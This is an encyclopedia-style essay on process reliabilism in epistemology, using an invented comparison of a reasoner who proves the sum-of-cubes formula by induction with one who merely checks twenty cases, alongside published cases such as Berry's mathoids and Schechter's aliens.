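# Reliabilism and the difference between reasoning and an unreliable but compelling method of proof

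## Justified belief and process reliabilism

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology on which a belief is justified if it comes from a way of forming beliefs that tends to lead to the truth. Frank Ramsey suggested something similar about knowledge in a note published posthumously in 1931, and Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the theory its standard form. The usual examples are sight and memory, but the theory is meant to cover mathematics too. Two people may arrive at the same theorem, one by reasoning and the other by a procedure that seems to him to be proof but gives truths only within a limited range. Whether a reliabilist can distinguish between them depends on exactly what counts toward reliability, and over which cases.

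### Justification, truth and knowledge

To call a belief justified is to appraise it favourably, as one the person holds in a way that makes it proper for her to believe. Justification is different from truth. Someone may believe for no reason that the number of stars in the universe is even, and happen to be right. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) uses this case to show that a lucky true belief is not knowledge. A justified belief can also be false. Most people would expect, with good reason, that two quarts of one liquid and two quarts of another make four quarts, but they would be wrong about water and carbon tetrachloride.

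Philosophers long described knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* retells one in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and correctly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, though Smith has no idea where Brown is. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it is not knowledge. Most epistemologists have since held that knowledge requires justification, but that justification and truth together are not enough for knowledge.

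Philosophers also distinguish between having good grounds for a belief and believing on those grounds. Suppose a student has proved that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, and also knows that n² + n equals n(n + 1). Together these establish that n² + n is even for every whole number n, so she has propositional justification for that theorem, meaning that she has good enough grounds to believe it, whether or not she does. A test question then asks whether n² + n is always even. She doesn't connect it with anything she has proved, guesses that it is, and comes to believe her guess. Her belief is true and she had excellent grounds for it, but she didn't form it because of them. She therefore lacks doxastic justification, which requires that someone actually hold the belief and hold it in the right way.

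Ichikawa and Jarvis, in *Hybrid Virtue Epistemology and the A Priori*, draw the same contrast between a person who guesses a hard theorem and one who reaches it by competent deduction. The theorem is equally worthy of belief in both cases, but the guesser came to believe it in a faulty way. Because the theorem is the same for everybody, any theory that separates good mathematical reasoning from bad must assess how a person came to believe it, which is the doxastic level.

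### Goldman's theory

Goldman's main subject was doxastic justification. He wanted to state when a belief is justified without using words like "evidence", "grounds" or "knows", much as a utilitarian states when an action is right by mentioning only happiness. He used mathematics to argue against an older proposal that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees that it is true. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so any belief in one would count as justified, even that of Goldman's character Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning.

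Another character, Humperdink, has learned some pseudo-logic from Elmer Fraud, a man he has no reason to trust as a logician. Fraud's rule is that any statement made of at least forty alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink applies the rule to such a statement and believes it. The seventh alternative is "I exist", so he cannot be wrong, but he has not noticed this. Goldman argues that the belief in both cases has a bad cause, and that no principle that ignores causes can be correct.

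Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, where reliability is roughly a tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly lead to truth. He listed confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, guesswork and hasty generalisation as plainly bad causes of belief, and these often lead to error.

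By a process he meant a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be general, because a single event has no success rate. One can write the rate as a fraction:

reliability = true beliefs produced ÷ all beliefs produced

with both numbers taken over some range of cases, a choice that Goldman left vague. He left the required score vague as well. It need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it at presumably well above one half. Justification also comes in degrees on this view. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing that it was one than someone who caught a glimpse from far away, since hasty looks at distant things go wrong more often.

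The simple fraction does not suit reasoning, however. Good reasoning from false premises will often end in a false conclusion, and that is hardly the fault of the reasoning. Goldman therefore separated processes that take beliefs as input, such as inference and memory, from those that do not, such as perception, and he judged the former by their conditional reliability:

conditional reliability = true conclusions from true inputs ÷ all conclusions from true inputs

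Suppose a person applies a rule of inference a hundred times. In forty cases, all her premises and conclusions are true. In the other sixty, at least one premise is false, and only fifteen of the conclusions are true. The rule's plain reliability is 55 out of 100, which looks poor. Its conditional reliability, which counts only the cases where all the premises are true, is 40 out of 40.

With this in hand Goldman could state the theory as a pair of principles, which in slightly simplified form are these:

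- If a belief results from a process that takes no beliefs as input, and the process is reliable, then the belief is justified.
- If a belief results from a process that takes beliefs as input, the process is conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are themselves justified, then the belief is justified.

A belief that is not justified in one of these ways is not justified at all. Near the end of the paper, Goldman tentatively added a proviso about evidence that a person ignores. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that his mind made up his memories of being seven. Jones continues to believe the memories. His memory is working well, but Goldman held that these beliefs are not justified, because Jones could and should have used another reliable process, weighing what his parents told him, which would have led him to give up the beliefs.

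### A deduction from justified premises

Suppose that this time the student does put her two pieces of knowledge together. She believes that every product of two consecutive whole numbers is even and that n² + n is such a product, so she infers that n² + n is even.

Her new belief was caused by an inference, which takes beliefs as input, so the principle for such processes applies. Her inference is valid, meaning that its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, so its conditional reliability is as high as it can be. The same principle applies to the inferences that led to her premises. She proved the premise about consecutive numbers earlier, from the facts that one of any two consecutive numbers is even and that an even number times any whole number is even. She derived the premise about n² + n with a line of algebra.

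The tracing back has to stop at some process that takes no beliefs as input. For perceptual knowledge, this process is easy to find. For logic, Goldman pointed to "seeing" that a simple logical truth holds. He took this to be a real but very fast psychological process that people cannot break into parts by introspection, just as a calculating prodigy cannot report how he does his sums. If the process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified, and each later inference passes that justification on until it reaches the theorem.

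Each part of this account is necessary. Beddor imagines Ken, who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art, and who infers the conjunction of these beliefs. Joining true beliefs with "and" never produces a falsehood, so the process is conditionally reliable, but Ken's conclusion is unjustified because the beliefs he infers it from are unjustified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Arthur justifiably believes a statement from which p follows, but he believes p only because he hopes it is true, so his belief in p is not based on that statement. The guessing student is in the same position.

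The theory also explains propositional justification, which Goldman called "ex ante" justification. A person has it for a claim if a reliable operation available to her would, when applied to her present state of mind, more or less immediately lead her to a justified belief in that claim. The student had it before she made the inference, because the inference was already available to her. Many philosophers reverse this order of explanation, beginning with grounds and defining a doxastically justified belief as one that rests on them. Ichikawa and Jarvis depart even further from Goldman, holding that everyone has propositional justification for truths of this kind, even people who cannot work them out.

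### Why the view appeals

Beddor's survey begins its case for reliabilism with the lists above. The processes people ordinarily regard as good are mostly reliable, and those they regard as bad are mostly not. Beddor finds this suggestive but not decisive, because good processes also tend to produce beliefs that fit the evidence, and people may be responding to that instead.

A more theoretical argument is that people want both true beliefs and justified ones, and it would be odd if these wishes were unrelated. Reliabilism connects them, because on this view a person who forms her beliefs in justified ways will tend to form true ones. Beddor also counts it in the theory's favour that it explains justification using terms such as "true", "cause" and "proportion", which are not themselves epistemic. If justification comes down to such things, it is part of the natural world, much as temperature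 is once physicists have explained it as the average energy of moving particles.

Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer's own mind, as it was for Descartes when he examined his beliefs. Externalists such as Goldman deny this. On his view, a person can be justified without knowing that she is and without being able to give her reasons. One of his examples is a person who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has long since forgotten it. A common example in the later literature is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones very accurately but cannot explain how. Many philosophers grant that she knows. Small children, who have no views about their own belief-forming processes, can also have justified beliefs.

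Externalism also allows a short reply to the sceptic, who argues that nobody can be justified in believing that she is sitting in a chair, since an evil demon might be producing the experience. Beddor replies on the reliabilist's behalf that if her senses are reliable, her belief is justified, whether or not she can prove it to the sceptic. She may even be justified in believing that it is justified, provided a reliable process, such as remembering how well her senses have served her, produced that further belief. Justification then depends partly on luck, because two people can have the same experiences and the same feeling of being right when only one of them is justified.

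### A priori belief, proof and basic steps

Mathematical beliefs are the usual examples of a priori beliefs. Moser (2011), in *A priori*, explains a priori knowledge as knowledge that does not need evidence from sensory experience; knowledge that does need it is empirical, or a posteriori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the difference with pairs of statements, such as "all crimson things are red" and "all recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red". Anyone who understands the words can work out that the first is true, but somebody has to look at some of the volumes to find out whether the second is. People need experience to acquire the concepts of crimson and red, but that experience does not serve as evidence.

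A priori justification does not guarantee truth, and a person can lose it. John Hawthorne gives the example of someone who works carefully through a mathematical proof and then receives evidence that he is mad, or that his proof is probably mistaken.

A proof, in the strict sense, is a finite series of statements, each of which is either a starting point or follows from earlier ones by a rule that never leads from truth to falsehood. Mathematicians seldom write out every step. A written proof is also distinct from a person's reasoning. A pupil can copy out a proof perfectly without understanding any of it, and gains no doxastic justification by doing so, since for reliabilists this justification depends on the pupil's mental process.

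Ichikawa and Jarvis observe that Hansel's argument, even if plainly valid, will not impress Gretel or support his own belief in the conclusion unless its premises already have some standing. If he defends them with a further argument, the same question arises about its premises. Sharon Berry's *Default reasonableness and the mathoids* (2012) lists three possibilities: the chain of supporting beliefs ends, goes in a circle, or never stops. Foundationalists think it ends in beliefs that do not depend on inference. Some of them hold that such beliefs need no justification from any source, and call them "default reasonable", a term from Hartry Field. Berry's working example is the belief that 0 + 1 = 1.

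A basic step is a belief or inference that a thinker may rely on without further argument. The definition includes inferences because premises alone never yield a conclusion without a thinker moving from one to the other. The standard example is modus ponens, which leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, compare it with affirming the consequent, which leads from "if p then q" and "q" to "p". Someone could reason by either rule without relying on anything more fundamental, but only modus ponens seems to be a rule that anyone is justified in using that way. Being justified in using a rule means, roughly, that when a person applies it to justified beliefs, her conclusion is justified because she reached it by that rule, unless something else counts against the conclusion.

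Enoch and Schechter give two reasons against the natural requirement that she first have a justified belief that her rule is reliable. A young child can reason well without any beliefs about rules. And the belief about reliability would itself have to be justified, presumably by more reasoning, which could lead to a regress or a circle.

Reliabilists do not need such a requirement. They hold that a starting belief is acceptable if a reliable process produced it, and that an inference is acceptable if it is conditionally reliable. Modus ponens is perfectly reliable in this sense, but affirming the consequent is not. For example, someone might reason that if it rained, the grass is wet, and that since the grass is wet, it rained, when in fact the sprinkler may have been on.

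Other philosophers start with the believer's abilities rather than the process. Ernest Sosa, for example, holds that a belief is justified because it comes from a competence, an ability that is supposed to make the beliefs it produces justified or known. Philosophers disagree about what a competence consists of.

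## Two agents who reach the same theorems, one by reasoning and one by an unreliable method

The student who worked out that n² + n is always even is an easy case for a reliabilist. Someone who reaches a theorem by a method that only seems to him to be proof is a harder one. The illustration that follows is an invented one and has no published source. Its three characters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, all come to believe that the first n cubes add up to a square:

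0³ + 1³ + 2³ + … + n³ = (n(n + 1)/2)²

When n is 4, for example, the left side is 0 + 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100, and the right side is 10² = 100.

### Ada's proof and Ben's check

Ada proves the formula by mathematical induction. She shows that it holds for n = 0, and then that if it holds for any number n it also holds for the next one. It therefore holds for 0, and so for 1, and so for 2, and so on without end. The first part is quick, since both sides are 0. For the second part she supposes that the formula holds for n and adds the next cube:

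n²(n + 1)²/4 + (n + 1)³ = (n + 1)²(n² + 4n + 4)/4 = ((n + 1)(n + 2)/2)²

The last expression is the original formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the proof is complete. It is the standard one, and *Proofs of 0³+1³+2³+3³+···+n³ = (n(n+1)/2)²* (2024) gives it in words next to an exercise in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Ben works out both sides for every n from 0 to 19. They match each time, and at n = 19 both are 36,100. He concludes that the formula holds for every n and believes he has proved it. He finds the step from twenty cases to all cases compelling, meaning that it seems obviously correct to him, just as induction does to Ada. He can't explain why twenty cases should be enough, and he would use the same method on any other claim about whole numbers.

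Someone else might check twenty cases, become fairly confident, and go on looking for a proof. This is an ordinary use of evidence, and mathematicians often find theorems this way. *Sum of cubes*, a set of course slides from Université Grenoble Alpes, begins with the first five sums of cubes, 1, 9, 36, 100 and 225. These are the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, which are themselves the sums of the first whole numbers. The slides call the resulting formula a guess, then prove it by induction. The guess is useful because induction requires a formula to prove, as Dueñez, Hamakiotes and Miller (2023) point out in *Sums of Powers by L'Hopital's Rule*. Ben has checked four times as many cases as the slides do, but he stops at the guess and sees nothing left to prove.

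### Why twenty cases are sometimes enough

For a large class of claims, Ben's check can never mislead him. A polynomial in n combines whole-number powers of n, as in 3n² − n + 5, and its degree is the highest power in it. Its roots are the values of n at which it equals zero. Suppose Ben is considering whether P(n) = Q(n) for every n, where P and Q are polynomials of degree at most 19. Let D = P − Q. Either D is zero everywhere or it is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 19. If the claim passes Ben's check, D has at least twenty roots, the whole numbers from 0 to 19.

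A nonzero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree. If r is a root, dividing the polynomial by (n − r) leaves no remainder and lowers the degree by one, and every other root of the original polynomial is also a root of the quotient. A polynomial of degree 19 therefore allows at most nineteen such divisions, because the nineteenth leaves a nonzero constant, which has no roots. Since D has twenty roots, it must be zero everywhere, so P(n) equals Q(n) for every n.

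The left side of the formula for cubes is not written as a polynomial, because the number of terms grows with n. But it is equal to one. Dueñez and colleagues prove that the sum of the first d-th powers is always a polynomial in n of degree d + 1. They begin with the formula for a geometric series:

1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ = (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1)

They differentiate both sides and multiply by x, doing this d times. Setting x equal to 1 then turns the left side into the sum of the d-th powers. The right side becomes 0/0, but L'Hôpital's rule, a standard way of finding the limit of such a fraction, gives a polynomial in n. The sum of cubes is therefore a polynomial of degree 4, and since the other side of Ben's formula also has degree 4, five cases would have been enough. His twenty cases are enough for any power-sum formula of degree at most 19, which covers sums of powers up to the eighteenth.

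Outside this class the check can fail. The simplest failure is an identity of degree 20:

n(n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − 19) = 0

It is true for each of the twenty numbers Ben tries, because one of the factors is always zero, but at n = 20 the product is more than two quintillion. A less contrived example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. This holds for every n from 0 to 39, which includes all the numbers Ben tries, but at n = 40 the value is 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41². The argument about roots does not apply here, because the claim that a polynomial's values are prime is not an equation between two polynomials. Ben would be just as sure of this claim as he is of the formula for cubes.

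### Cleo's use of the same check

Cleo does the same twenty calculations as Ben. She also knows that both sides of the formula are polynomials of degree at most 19, and that two such polynomials must be equal everywhere if they agree at twenty values. Her calculations are premises in a valid argument for the theorem. She would notice that this argument does not apply to n² + n + 41, and would not regard twenty primes as proof that the expression always gives a prime.

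She could even use this kind of check to find the formula. Knowing that the sum of cubes is a polynomial of degree 4, and that it is 0 when n is 0, she can write it as an + bn² + cn³ + dn⁴. The sums for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 9, 36 and 100, which gives her four equations in four unknowns. The only solution is a = 0, b = 1/4, c = 1/2 and d = 1/4, which gives the formula Ada proved. Dueñez and colleagues recommend this method for sums of powers in general, because the equations always have exactly one solution.

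Checking a finite number of cases can therefore be part of a good proof. Ben and Cleo might hand in identical pages, each with twenty lines of arithmetic and a general conclusion. If only Cleo's belief is justified in the way that belief in a proved theorem is, they must differ in how they get from the arithmetic to the conclusion. If Ichikawa and Jarvis are right, Ben has propositional justification for the theorem whatever he does, but he may lack doxastic justification.

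### Inferences that are valid but too quick

Philosophers have discussed several reasoners who skip the work of a proof, but most of them, unlike Ben, use a method that never fails. Paul Boghossian described the best-known one in his half of *Blind Reasoning* (2003), a two-part exchange with Williamson about deduction. Boghossian asks when a deduction passes justification on from premises to conclusion, and he first considers a simple externalist answer. On this answer, a thinker's conclusion is justified if she is justified in believing her premises, that justification doesn't depend on her already being justified in believing the conclusion, and her pattern of inference can never lead from truth to falsehood.

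His counterexample uses Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ is never equal to zⁿ when x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose someone notices that 13, 16, 17 and 5 are positive whole numbers and that 5 is greater than 2. She infers, in a single step, that 13⁵ + 16⁵ is not equal to 17⁵. She is right, since the two sides are 1,419,869 and 1,419,857. Her inference meets all three conditions, and it could not have led her to a falsehood whatever numbers she had started with. Boghossian thinks it absurd to suppose that anyone who infers this way is justified in her conclusion, whether or not she knows of Wiles's proof or has done the arithmetic. Demont (2008), in *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, finds the example convincing and considers it a puzzle for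 anyone who holds the simple view. Some philosophers answer that the view should cover only simple inferences, but they have to explain what makes an inference simple.

Boghossian compares this reasoner to Norman, a character invented by Laurence BonJour. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Boghossian denies that this belief is justified because he thinks Norman is irresponsible to hold it, and that believers can't be to blame for holding a justified belief.

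Schechter, in *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, considers a settled habit of inference instead of a single inference. He imagines aliens who see no need for Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they have a proof four lines long. They suppose that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers with n greater than 2, infer directly that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ, and generalise. Schechter stipulates that the aliens do no rapid calculation in the background. They otherwise reason exactly as people do, and they treat this rule as being as basic as modus ponens.

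Schechter judges that the aliens' belief in the theorem is unjustified, and argues that the fault lies in their use of the Fermat rule as well as in the beliefs it produces. A person who applies modus ponens to unjustified premises makes one mistake, which is believing the premises. An alien who applies the Fermat rule to an unjustified belief makes two, because using the rule is also a mistake. Schechter allows that someone might grant the aliens a little justification, but this would still leave a large difference of degree to explain.

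Reliability cannot explain the difference, because both rules are perfectly reliable. The aliens may also find their rule as obvious as people find modus ponens, and be just as unable to stop using it. Schechter imagines a version in which the aliens infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q" only with the extra premise that the Fermat rule preserves truth. Each side then sees the other as taking a leap, since the aliens think people need that premise too.

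Dogramaci (2013), in *Communist Conventions for Deductive Reasoning*, reaches a similar verdict with an example from pure logic. Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is true whatever p and q stand for, but few people can see this at a glance. A thinker who accepts every statement of that form, without any premises, is following a rule that can never lead to a false belief. Dogramaci holds that the rule is still not rational, at least in an everyday sense in which modus ponens is rational.

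### The mathoids and the doctoroids

Berry's mathoids, unlike Schechter's aliens, have an ordinary human childhood and a definite source for their powers. Somebody alters the minds of a group of first graders so that a selection of useful theorems, including Fermat's last theorem, comes to seem immediately obvious to them, much as 0 + 1 = 1 and the principle of induction seem obvious to other people. The children then go to live in a colony of mathoids, where nobody tells them what happened. They therefore have no evidence that their convictions came from a reliable process, but they also never meet a sceptical outsider who might give them reason to doubt.

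The mathoids never look for a proof of Fermat's last theorem, for the same reason that few people look for a proof of 0 + 1 = 1. They start from it and derive further results in a few lines. Experienced mathematicians skip steps too, but if challenged, a mathematician can usually fill the gap fairly quickly with an argument from less controversial premises. If she can't, she may still remember a proof or have learned of one from somebody else. A mathoid who read Wiles's proof would agree with every line, but she is no better able to construct it than most people are. Philosophers who deny that the mathoids know the theorem regard the missing argument as a hole in their proofs. On this view, a mathoid who derives a further result from the theorem knows only that the result is true if the theorem is.

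Berry's doctoroids are a variation on the same idea. To save six years of medical training, engineers create beings who find certain truths of medicine and organic chemistry obvious. As soon as a doctoroid wonders what smoking does to people, it seems plain to him that smoking causes cancer, and he feels no need for a study. His medical beliefs are true, coherent, and reliably produced. If a priori knowledge required nothing more, he would know a priori that smoking causes cancer, and someone like him could know the periodic table in the same way. Berry does not insist that the doctoroids lack knowledge, but uses them to show how much one must accept in order to conclude, from reliability and coherence alone, that the mathoids know. A reliabilist might call the doctoroids' beliefs justified, but would still have to decide whether to call them a priori, since their evidence includes no sensory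 experience.

The table below compares these agents. The range for Ada, Ben and Cleo is the polynomial identities of degree at most 19, and for the others it is the set of claims that their special rule or conviction covers.

| Agent | Compelling to the user? | Reliable within the range? | Reliable beyond it? | Able to support the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, back to the principle of induction |
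| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | Yes | Yes | She does not rely on the check there | Yes, with the fact about roots |
| Boghossian's reasoner | Not specified | Yes | The rule does not apply there | No |
| Schechter's aliens | Yes | Yes | The rule does not apply there | No |
| Mathoids | Yes | Yes | The special convictions do not extend there | No |
| Doctoroids | Yes | Yes, given the actual laws of nature | The special convictions do not extend there | No |

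Because the mathoids' method is reliable, their case tests whether reliability is enough for justification. If their beliefs are unjustified, it is not enough. Ben's case cannot show this, because his method is unreliable and produces falsehoods as well as theorems. His case tests whether a reliabilist can give good reasons for counting some cases and not others when measuring how reliable a method is.

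Ada's entry in the last column is weaker than it may look. She can defend each line of her algebra, but if someone asks why she accepts induction, she can offer little except principles that are no more basic, such as the principle that if some whole number has a property, there is a least whole number that has it. Induction and this principle are each easy to derive from the other. Ada also runs out of reasons, though much later than the mathoids do.

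### Who thinks the mathoids know

Berry reports that a number of philosophers drawn to foundationalism deny that the mathoids have knowledge, while others, with strong reliabilist or coherentist leanings, find it trivial that they do. Coherentists hold that beliefs gain justification by fitting together, and the mathoids' mathematical beliefs certainly fit together. The mathoids can, for example, derive Fermat's last theorem from other theorems that most people would find just as far from obvious.

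Dogramaci mentions that Michael Huemer and Richard Foley might call even Peirce's rule rational, provided that the person using it has a suitable intuition or is deeply committed to its reliability. The rule's actual reliability would not be their reason. Ben is as convinced of his check as Ada is of her proof, so such a view would seem to favour him too, and it would then have difficulty distinguishing between the two.

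Berry concludes that philosophers should give up the intuition against the mathoids, at least if they believe that a priori knowledge begins with default reasonable beliefs. Berry argues that no available theory provides a principled difference between the mathoids' starting points and everyone else's. Assuming Fermat's last theorem is as safe from error as assuming that 0 + 1 = 1, since both are necessary truths. Requiring an explanation of how people came to have accurate mathematical intuitions also fails to separate the two groups. If people must already have the explanation, hardly anyone knows that 0 + 1 = 1, because philosophers themselves struggle to provide one. If it is enough that they could discover it, the mathoids qualify, because they could find out what happened to them in first grade.

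Berry describes three possible responses and does not choose between them. Philosophers could ground a priori knowledge in something other than default reasonable beliefs, perhaps coherence or some experience of rational insight, though similar problems arise there. They could also reject the mathoids' starting points but admit that the line between acceptable and unacceptable ones reflects nothing deeper than human psychology. Being a proper starting point would then be rather like being edible, which depends on what people can eat. Or they could accept the mathoids' starting points and the possibility that suitable creatures could know any necessary truth a priori.

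If the mathoids do know, we still need to explain why so many people think they don't. Berry starts with discussions, in which a good argument reaches its conclusion from premises the other person believes, by steps the other person accepts. Berry suggests that the idea of an argument that is adequate regardless of who is listening is an idealised version of this, based on abilities and dispositions that normal human beings share. The mathoids' assumptions are far from anything a normal person would grant, so their arguments seem inadequate, even if they lack nothing of general importance for knowledge.

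Dogramaci gives a related explanation for the negative view of Peirce's rule. Suppose a team of mathematicians recruits a member who uses the rule and announces results in one line. His colleagues cannot tell these announcements from wild guesses until they prove the results in the usual way, so he saves them no work. People who all reason by the same rules can trust one another's reports, and criticising those who use other rules helps to keep everyone using the same ones. The team could instead check the new member's record and trust him if it is good, but Dogramaci thinks that this would be less efficient.

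These explanations weaken the case against the mathoids by describing how people could come to have the intuition even if it were mistaken, but they do not establish that it is mistaken. Schechter, for one, still holds that the aliens' rule and modus ponens really differ in how responsible it is to use them.

Neither explanation supports Ben's method. A society of people like Ben would accept one another's arguments without hesitation, and so would agree that n² + n + 41 is always prime. Dogramaci says explicitly that a team has to coordinate on valid rules, because a team that agrees on an invalid one will do badly. The objection to Ben is that his step is bad, regardless of who is listening.

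### Whether it is enough to call Ben unreliable

A reliabilist may reasonably question whether Ben's case is a problem for reliabilism. His method leads to false beliefs about primes and about polynomials of high degree, so it is unreliable, and his belief in the formula for cubes is unjustified. Most people would agree that it is unjustified, and the reliabilist's reply is correct for the story so far.

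A critic who wants to use Ben as an objection to reliabilism has to add to his story. Suppose every exercise at Ben's school is a polynomial identity of degree at most 19, and he never thinks about mathematics outside school. Every general claim he comes to believe through his check is then true. The critic would have to show that a reliabilist has good reason to use some range of cases over which Ben's method is as reliable as Ada's, and that Ben's belief is still unjustified. She would also have to show that the reliabilist cannot avoid the problem by picking a wider range just because it gives the answer he wants. This last point matters because Goldman left the range vague, and because respectable methods such as eyesight also fail outside their proper conditions.

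The critic can argue that Ben's ignorance of polynomials is more of a defect than a chicken-sexer's inability to explain how he does it, even if Ben will only ever meet identities of low degree and his habit is therefore reliable. Cleo has done the same arithmetic as Ben, but her knowledge about roots gives her a reason to generalise from it that he lacks. Ben would also have been equally confident about n² + n + 41 if anyone had mentioned it, so his confidence in the formula for cubes does not depend on the feature that makes that formula safe to check in this way.

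A reliabilist could describe Ben's method more narrowly, as checking twenty cases of an identity of low degree. If Ben became convinced only of such identities, without knowing that he was responding to their degree, this description would be fair and his method would never fail. But he would then be very like a mathoid, and whether his beliefs were justified would depend on whether the mathoids' beliefs are, which is disputed. Ben as first described, however, becomes convinced of every claim that passes his check.

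None of the published reasoners above has a method that works perfectly in one range and fails outside it. Goldman's Humperdink comes close, since he applies a worthless rule to a statement that happens to be true, but he succeeds on only one statement, while Ben succeeds on infinitely many. Berry's case is closer in structure, though it is an objection to Enoch and Schechter's account of basic methods, not to reliabilism. In it, everything more than five feet away from a person is pea soup, which turns into ordinary objects as she approaches and so always looks normal to her. When she infers what the world is like from what she sees, she is right about nearby things and wrong about everything else. She cannot notice the boundary from where she stands, whereas Ben could find the limit of his method with one more calculation, by trying n = 20 in the identity of degree 20.

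## How the verdict depends on the range over which reliability is measured

Ben's check never fails on the identities he meets at school, but it often fails on claims about whole numbers in general. A critic of reliabilism can use this to argue that reliability does not explain why Ada's belief in the formula for cubes is justified while Ben's is not. The argument has three premises:

1. Over the narrow range in which Ben works, he is at least as reliable as Ada.
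2. Over a wide enough range, both of them are unreliable.
3. Choosing a range because it separates them would explain nothing, since whoever chooses it must already know which of the two is justified.

The argument also depends on the assumption that Ben's belief is unjustified even if he never leaves school. A reliabilist could deny this, but she would then have to accept that a pupil who mistakes twenty cases for a proof is as well justified as a pupil who has an actual proof.

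### Ben's score and Ada's score

Let each person's score be the share of truths among the general claims that he or she accepts as proved. Suppose that Ada slips once in every 1,000 steps, and that one slip does not make another more likely. Then:

chance of no slip in L steps = 0.999ᴸ

This is about 0.98 for a proof of 20 steps and 0.37 for one of 1,000, and it drops below one half at 693 steps. The slip rate is invented, and how often real mathematicians make mistakes is an empirical question. Ada's score will be somewhat higher than these figures, because a proof with a mistake can still end in a true theorem.

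If the exercises at Ben's school take about 20 steps to prove, Ada scores at least 98 per cent there. Ben does better, even if he is just as careless. If he miscalculates while checking a true identity, the two sides don't match and he doesn't accept it, which adds no false theorem. To accept a false identity of degree 4, he would have to slip at least sixteen times, because two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than four of his twenty values. Each slip would also have to make the two sides equal. At one slip per 1,000 calculations, the chance of sixteen slips in the required places is one in 10⁴⁸. A single slip could mislead him about some identities of degree 19, but only if it produced the exact number needed to make the two sides equal. The premise about the narrow range is therefore safe.

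Outside that range Ben's results get worse, and how much worse depends on where one stops counting. Having accepted that n² + n + 41 is always prime, he will infer that it is prime for each particular n. The general claim is simply false, but many of the particular ones are true:

| Values of n | Primes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| 0 to 99 | 86 of 100 | 86% |
| 0 to 999 | 581 of 1,000 | 58.1% |

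The share tends to zero as the range grows. If reliability means a score well above one half, Ben's inferences about particular values are reliable when measured over the range up to 99, but their reliability is doubtful over the range up to 999, although he makes them all the same way.

Ada's results also get worse if the range includes enough proofs of 1,000 steps or more. But this counts her slips as part of her method, and there is a case for leaving them out. Alston (1995) argues in *How to Think about Reliability* that we should assess the process that actually operates in the believer's mind, which he describes as a function from features of the input to the content of the belief. In deduction, the function is a rule of inference. If someone infers that Jim will come to the party from "Jim will come if he is well" and "Jim is well", they may be following modus ponens or a worse rule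 that happens to give the same answer here. Alston holds that there is a fact about which rule they are following, and that we can investigate it by seeing what they infer in other cases.

Ada's rules are valid, and Alston remarks that, leaving aside sceptical doubts about the a priori, valid deduction seems to be conditionally reliable in every possible situation. On his account, someone who makes a slip in algebra is presumably using some other function at that moment. If so, Ada's method is 100 per cent reliable at every length of proof, and the premise that both of them are unreliable over a wide range is false.

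Ignoring slips does not favour Ada unfairly, because if we also ignore Ben's arithmetical slips, his step from twenty cases to all cases still fails. But reliabilism began from the observation that some ways of forming beliefs mostly lead people to the truth, and a person who tries to follow valid rules through a very long proof may not reach the truth most of the time. A reliabilist who ignores slips is assessing the rules Ada follows rather than how well she does by trying to follow them.

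### Why there is no score over all claims

If a reliabilist tried to avoid choosing a range by counting every claim about whole numbers, Ben would have no definite score, because his method would lead him to both infinitely many falsehoods and infinitely many truths. The claim that every whole number is below 20 passes his check, because the numbers from 0 to 19 are all below 20, but it is false. The same is true of the claim that every whole number is below k, for each k larger than 20. The truths include n + k = k + n for each k.

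When there are infinitely many truths and infinitely many falsehoods, the proportion of truths has no value until the claims are put in order. If truths and falsehoods alternate, the proportion settles at one half. The same claims can also be listed with ninety-nine truths before each falsehood, which gives 99 per cent, or with ninety-nine falsehoods before each truth, which gives 1 per cent. Listing the claims by length gives a definite order, but that order depends on the notation.

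The alternative is to give each claim a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and to divide the total weight of the truths Ben would accept by the total weight of everything he would accept. He scores 100 per cent if the weights reflect what he is likely to meet at school, but other weights can give him almost any score.

If we ignore Ada's slips, every theorem she proves is true, so her score is 100 per cent whatever order the theorems are taken in and however they are weighted. If her slips count, her score depends on how much weight goes to long proofs.

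### Brandom on reference classes

Robert Brandom raised the same difficulty for perception in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). A probability is always relative to a group of cases, called its reference class. Brandom argues that a person's reliability is an objective matter once someone has chosen the reference class, but that no fact about the world determines which class to choose.

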